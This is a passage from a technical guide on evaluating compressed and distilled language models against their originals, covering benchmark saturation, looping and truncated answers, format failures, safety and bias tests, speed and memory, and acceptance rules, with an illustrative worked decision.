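| Tool use | Wrong functions or values; unfinished tasks | BFCL for function calls; ACBench for longer tasks | Correct calls don't guarantee a finished task |
| Other languages | Losses that English tests miss | Written answers in each language users speak | Multiple-choice tests hide much of the loss |
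| Safety, bias and privacy | Weaker refusals; new stereotypes; leaked data | The TrustLLM tests, each scored separately | Automatic judges make mistakes |
| Confidence | Wrong answers that look certain | Calibration error on the short written answers | It can improve when a model is badly damaged |
| Speed and memory | Smaller savings than expected | The target hardware, with realistic inputs | File size is a poor guide to speed |

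The last two checks, confidence and speed, take little work. The confidence check comes late because it reuses earlier answers, and the speed check does because the final speed depends on settings that may change during testing. A rough speed check at the start is still worthwhile, since a compressed model that saves nothing on the target hardware needs no further tests.

To check confidence, the engineer sorts the short answers into bands by the probability the model gave them and compares each band's average probability with its accuracy. If the original model was right on 80% of its high-confidence answers and the compressed model is right on only 60%, any product that hides low-confidence answers will need a new cut-off.

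#### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the original model gets nearly every question right. It usually scores the right answers well above the alternatives, so mild damage changes few answers. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025) reports that rounding Qwen2.5-14B's weights to 4 bits barely changed its GSM8K score, which went from 94.3% to 94.7%. But its average on six tests of sorting random numbers fell from 74.6% to 69.6%.

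The choice of test can reverse a decision. In *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Benazir, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed 30% of the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using different calibration texts. Calibrating on the general web text C4 gave better results on GSM8K and a version of MMLU than calibrating on the recommended mixture. But the C4 version scored only 29.7% on a harder mathematics test, compared with 53.9% for the mixture version, and 28.1% on the programming test HumanEval, compared with 71.3%. On MBPP, another programming test, the C4 version scored higher, with 52.4% compared with 14.8%, so some of the programming failures may come from the format of the answers.

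An engineer should therefore choose tests by the original model's score. The original must get enough questions right to leave room for the compressed or distilled model to score lower, and enough wrong that the test clearly includes questions near the limit of the original's ability.

#### Single commands and whole tasks

Tool use should be tested on complete tasks because small losses can add up. In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on ACBench, their set of 12 tasks for models that plan and act. Quantization to 4 bits reduced performance by only 1% to 3% on planning workflows and calling tools, but by 10% to 15% on real-world applications.

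Small losses on each call could compound into a gap of that size, as they can over the steps of a long solution, although the applications also differ from the simpler tests in other ways. Either way, an engineer who tested only single calls would underestimate the loss.

### Loops, truncated answers and broken formats

Accuracy counts all failed answers equally, even though some failures are easy to fix. In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, Jha (2026) removed three quarters of the experts from Ornith-1.5-122B, an open reasoning model. The pruned model solved 71 of 120 LiveCodeBench programming problems. On 44 problems, it repeated the same passage until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens.

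The unpruned model, at the same 2-bit precision, solved 107 problems and never looped. The two files store identical values for the experts they share, which suggests that pruning caused the loops. But quantization can also cause loops. Jha cites Alimaskina and colleagues, who saw them in 2-bit reasoning models with 8 and 32 billion weights.

The unpruned model also ran out of tokens on 11 problems, but without repeating itself. A higher token limit might let it finish those answers, while a looping model would only repeat itself for longer. Engineers should therefore count the two failures separately.

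A presence penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared in recent text, raised the pruned model's result from 71 to 86. Jha had to apply it to the last 20,480 tokens because many of the repeated passages were longer than the 64 tokens the program covers by default.

Another remedy is to stop a reply when its ending starts to repeat, then try again with different random choices. On 130 other problems, allowing three attempts instead of one raised the number solved from 89 to 104. Retrying can't work if the program always picks the most probable token, because the new attempt would normally repeat the old one. On saved replies, the stopping rule caught 72 of the 74 that had run to the limit and would have wrongly stopped 2 of 360 good ones.

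Neither remedy restores a lost ability. With both, a pruned version of another model, Laguna-S-2.1, solved 36 of the 130 problems, while the original solved 119. If a product will use these remedies, the engineer should apply them to both the original and compressed models during testing and include abandoned attempts in the cost.

#### Good content in a broken format

In *Prune, Don't Merge*, Rasymas and Kvedaras compressed Qwen3-30B either by deleting experts or by merging them into the remaining ones. They tested the compressed models on five tasks from Hostinger, a web-hosting company. The longest task was to write a marketing email as a web page inside JSON.

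After merging halved the number of experts, 215 of 2,000 replies reached the 32,768-token limit, compared with 6 for the original model. The total length of the replies nearly doubled, and much of the cost of producing them would rise in proportion. The share of replies with invalid JSON rose from 1.1% to 12.2%, and the share of emails too wide for a phone screen from 10% to 52%.

The emails that passed every format check were nearly as good as before, averaging 73 points out of 100 compared with 79. Failed checks accounted for about nine tenths of the fall in the overall score. Someone who saw only that score might conclude that the model could no longer write marketing emails.

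Another task asked for a short description of a web address in the user's language, and the English instructions suggested opening with "This domain is". Some compressed models copied the first words in English and then switched languages, producing openings such as "This dominio es", a fault that an English test could not reveal. The model with a quarter of its experts merged away began 39.6% of its non-English descriptions this way, compared with 3.3% for the original.

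Format checks can also make compression look better than it is. Under the company's strict rules, the original model scored 26 points for its emails, mainly because it often left out the outermost tag of the web page. A version with a quarter of its experts deleted scored 51. When Rasymas and Kvedaras relaxed two of the rules, the models scored 70 and 71, so the apparent improvement was mostly due to how often each model included that tag.

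Errors may also come from the scoring program. Srivastava and colleagues reported that human markers and GPT-4 Turbo both gave Llama-3.1-8B a score of 81 on 100 GSM8K problems, while the standard scoring in lm-evaluation-harness gave it 22.

An engineer can handle all these cases by giving each answer one of five labels: right, wrong, unreadable, cut off while repeating, or cut off while still working. Unreadable answers are a reason to check the format rules or the marking program, and answers cut off while still working are a reason to raise the limit. If many answers are labeled wrong, the compression was usually too aggressive.

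#### Perplexity of the model's own answers

The engineer can also measure how well the original model predicts the compressed model's answers, which Rasymas and Kvedaras call cross-perplexity. This avoids a weakness of ordinary perplexity because the answers contain the compressed model's own mistakes. In their tests, cross-perplexity's ranking of a model's versions had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with their actual quality. The rate of loops did slightly better, at 0.74.

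These figures come from only ten comparisons of five versions each. Long repetition is also easy to predict, so a looping answer could have a good cross-perplexity. The engineer should use the measure together with a count of loops.

### Safety, bias and privacy

Researchers have studied the trustworthiness of compressed models since at least 2024, when Hong, Duan and colleagues published *Decoding Compressed Trust*. *LLMCBench*, a benchmark for compression methods published the same year, included tests of truthfulness and of resistance to hostile or unfamiliar input. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) extended the study of trustworthiness to low-rank compression.

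In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared quantized and pruned models on ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. Quantization to 4 bits changed Qwen2.5-7B's overall score by less than half a point. Pruning usually did more harm, especially when it followed a fixed pattern.

The overall score can hide serious losses. Pruning Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern lowered the overall score only from 59.5% to 55.3%, but the ethics score fell from 81% to 60% and robustness from 72% to 47%. A rise in fairness from 36% to 72% offset most of these losses.

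Pruning probably did not make the model twice as fair. The fairness score also varies strangely among uncompressed models, from 72% for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 28% for Qwen2.5-7B. An engineer should read the model's answers before treating such a change as an improvement.

Lin and colleagues reported good results for quantization, but they didn't test whether models refuse harmful requests or resist jailbreaks, which are the most urgent questions for a public chatbot. These behaviors need their own tests, because von Rad and colleagues found that retained performance doesn't predict safety. The test set should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because otherwise a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe.

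### Speed, memory and a smaller model of equal cost

Compression often reduces running time and memory use by less than it reduces file size. In tests by von Rad and colleagues, the 4-bit GPTQ version of Llama-3.1-8B was about a third of the original's size but produced about as many tokens per second when serving many requests, though its response time fell from 955 to 730 milliseconds. The 8-bit SmoothQuant version took up 8.5 GB on disk but used as much graphics memory during the test as the original.

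Saving memory can also slow a model down. Benazir and colleagues pruned Qwen3-30B and quantized it to 4 bits, which reduced its peak memory on an H100 graphics processor from 60.3 GB to 17.1 GB and made it write 1.3 times as fast. Storing the KV cache in 8 bits saved another 1.4 GB, but with inputs of about 32,000 tokens it slowed the model's writing to 63% of its previous speed, because the processor had to convert the stored values back at every step.

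The gains also depend on the hardware. On the H100, the 4-bit version of the unpruned model processed long prompts 1.36 times as fast as the original. On an Apple M1 Max, using 4 bits instead of 8 saved memory but did not speed up prompt processing. The engineer therefore has to measure speed and memory on the machine that will run the product, with inputs as long as users will send.

#### The rival that needs no compression

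A compressed model is an alternative to smaller models as well as to its original. Srivastava and colleagues found that the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-14B scored higher on GSM8K than the uncompressed Qwen2.5-7B (94.7% versus 91.8%) and took up less space (9.4 GB versus 15 GB).

Pruning gave the opposite result. A pruned Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.9% on GSM8K, down from 83.5%. The uncompressed Qwen2.5-3B scored 84.7% while using less than half the memory. The two models come from different families, but that doesn't matter to a company that can use either.

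Lin and colleagues compared the 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-1.5B with the uncompressed Qwen2.5-0.5B on four measures of trustworthiness, and the larger, quantized model did better on all of them. They consider the two models similar in the resources needed to run them, although they estimate that the quantized model takes up to 1.5 times as long per token.

A fair comparison gives each model the same memory budget and the same compute budget per finished answer. The compute budget should include loops and repeated attempts, because a model that uses little compute per token can still use a lot per finished answer if it often writes 32,000 tokens without reaching one.

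### Acceptance rules

The simplest rule is to average the retention over all tests and require, say, 93%, but a good result on one test can then make up for a bad one on another. The pruned, 4-bit Qwen3-30B retained 93.5% of its average score over seven tests, so it would pass even though it retained only 87% on both MMLU and HumanEval. Benazir and colleagues' summary score for this kind of compression is even higher, at 96.35, because it also averages in another model that lost very little.

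Some formulas hide a low score more than an ordinary average does. *LLMCBench* combines truthfulness and robustness with a root mean square, which gives more weight to the higher value. If a model retains 100% of one and 60% of the other, the ordinary average is 80% and the root mean square is 82%.

Benazir and colleagues also propose a score that penalizes uneven losses. It multiplies the geometric mean of the retentions by the lowest retention divided by the highest. A model that retains 90% on every test scores 90. Oddly, improving on one test can lower the score. If a model retains 100% on two tests and then improves to 110% on one of them, its score falls from 100 to 95.

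#### The win-and-tie rate

Hauzenberger and colleagues count the tests on which a student matches its teacher. They chose this approach for their distilled models because an average can hide large losses on some tests, and because retention is unreliable when the teacher's own score is close to zero. If *S* and *T* are the student's and teacher's accuracies on a test, and α is the tolerance, the win-and-tie rate is

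$$C_\alpha=\frac{\text{number of tests with } S\ge(1-\alpha)T}{\text{total number of tests}}.$$

With a tolerance of 0.05, a student ties with its teacher if it keeps at least 95% of the teacher's score. The researchers summarize a student by α\*, the smallest tolerance at which it wins or ties on at least half of the tests. On written tests, α\* was 0.02 and 0.05 for their students of the chat models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, respectively.

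They call distillation "lossless" if the student wins or ties on half the tests with no tolerance. That is a generous definition, since the student could score zero on the other half. The rate is reasonable for comparing distillation methods, but α\* doesn't measure how badly a student fails on its worst tests, such as retrieval from long texts, where these students still fell short.

#### A minimum for each ability

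The safest rule for a product is to require a minimum score on every ability its users need. This is the same as requiring a win-and-tie rate of 100% at a chosen tolerance. For example, a minimum of 93% of the original model's score corresponds to a tolerance of 0.07.

For multiple-choice tests, the engineer should apply the limit after correcting for guessing. If the original model scores 60% on a test with four options, retaining 93% of that score means retaining only 88% of the margin above the 25% expected from guessing.

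The limit should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If the original model answers 90% of questions correctly, a retention of 93% allows the share of wrong answers to rise from 10% to 16.3%. Safety tests need a fixed limit on the number of failures, because a ratio is particularly misleading there. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests could drop to 92% and still retain 93% of its original refusal rate, even though it would comply with eight times as many harmful requests.

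Even with a limit fixed in advance, the decision can be very close. Jha added trained corrections to the pruned Ornith model and required it to lose no more than 2 points on two older programming tests. It lost 1.9 points on one of them, and one more failure would have broken the rule. The uncertainty range for that result ran from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 1.6. Jha accepted the model under the rule but described the result as only weak evidence against a large loss.

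### A worked decision

Suppose a company has two compressed versions of the same model. Its users need both multiple-choice classification and written reasoning, and it requires each version to retain 93% of the original model's performance on each task. The figures are invented, and retention is already corrected for guessing.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity divided by the original's | 1.01 | 1.04 |
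| Retention, multiple choice | 98% | 97% |
| Retention, written reasoning | 80% | 95% |
| Average retention | 89% | 96% |
| α\* (lower is better) | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Score with penalty for unevenness | 72 | 94 |
| 93% minimum on both | Fails | Passes |

Candidate A has better perplexity and a better multiple-choice score than Candidate B, so an engineer who ran only those two tests would choose it. It fails the acceptance rule because it has lost a fifth of the original model's performance on written reasoning. Candidate B does slightly worse on the first two tests but meets both requirements.

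Candidate A also has the better α\*, because a good result on one of the two tests is enough for that measure. Average retention correctly favours B here, but only because the two abilities have equal weight. With five multiple-choice tests and one reasoning test, A would average 95% and pass a rule that required 93%.

The company should then check whether B's pass could be luck. Suppose the reasoning test has 500 problems and the original solves 400, so the minimum is 372. B solves 380, having lost 50 of the original's correct answers and gained 30 others. With 80 changed answers, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √80, or 9 problems. B is only 8 problems above the minimum, so it could easily fail on another set of problems. With 2,000 problems and the same proportions, B would be 32 above the minimum with a standard error of 18, which is more convincing.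 A solves only 320, which is too far below the minimum for chance to explain.

Finally, B has to beat the smaller uncompressed model that fits the same budget. If that model solves 390 of the 500 problems and does as well as B on the other tests, the company should use it, even though B passed.

### What a small team can omit

A complete evaluation is a large project. *ACE-Compression* (2026) compares the abilities of compressed models with those of their originals, testing more than 35 model versions on over 25,000 questions and 1,785 role-playing dialogues. Even a narrow test can take hours if the answers are long. Jha needed 14.5 hours on one machine to compare two versions of the Ornith model on 194 programming problems, with each version attempting 64 of them twice.

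A small team can skip tests of abilities that its product doesn't use. For example, a program that sorts English emails into folders doesn't need tests of tool use, long inputs or other languages. The team can also skip most public benchmarks if it has a few hundred real requests with answers it can check. These requests are closer to the intended use, and they include the product's own format rules.

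The choice of tests also depends on how strong the compression is. A low-risk product with 8-bit weights may need only a perplexity check, a few hundred real requests and a speed test. Pruned models, models with 3-bit weights and hybrid students also need the long reasoning tests if users need reasoning. A hybrid student needs a long-input test too if users send long documents.

The team should almost always run the original model on the same questions and read at least a small batch of the compressed model's answers, including the longest ones. If the public can use the product, the team should also repeat the original's safety tests on the compressed model. If the team can't run a test, it can restrict the product instead, for example by limiting input length or using the original model for the kinds of request it hasn't tested on the compressed one.
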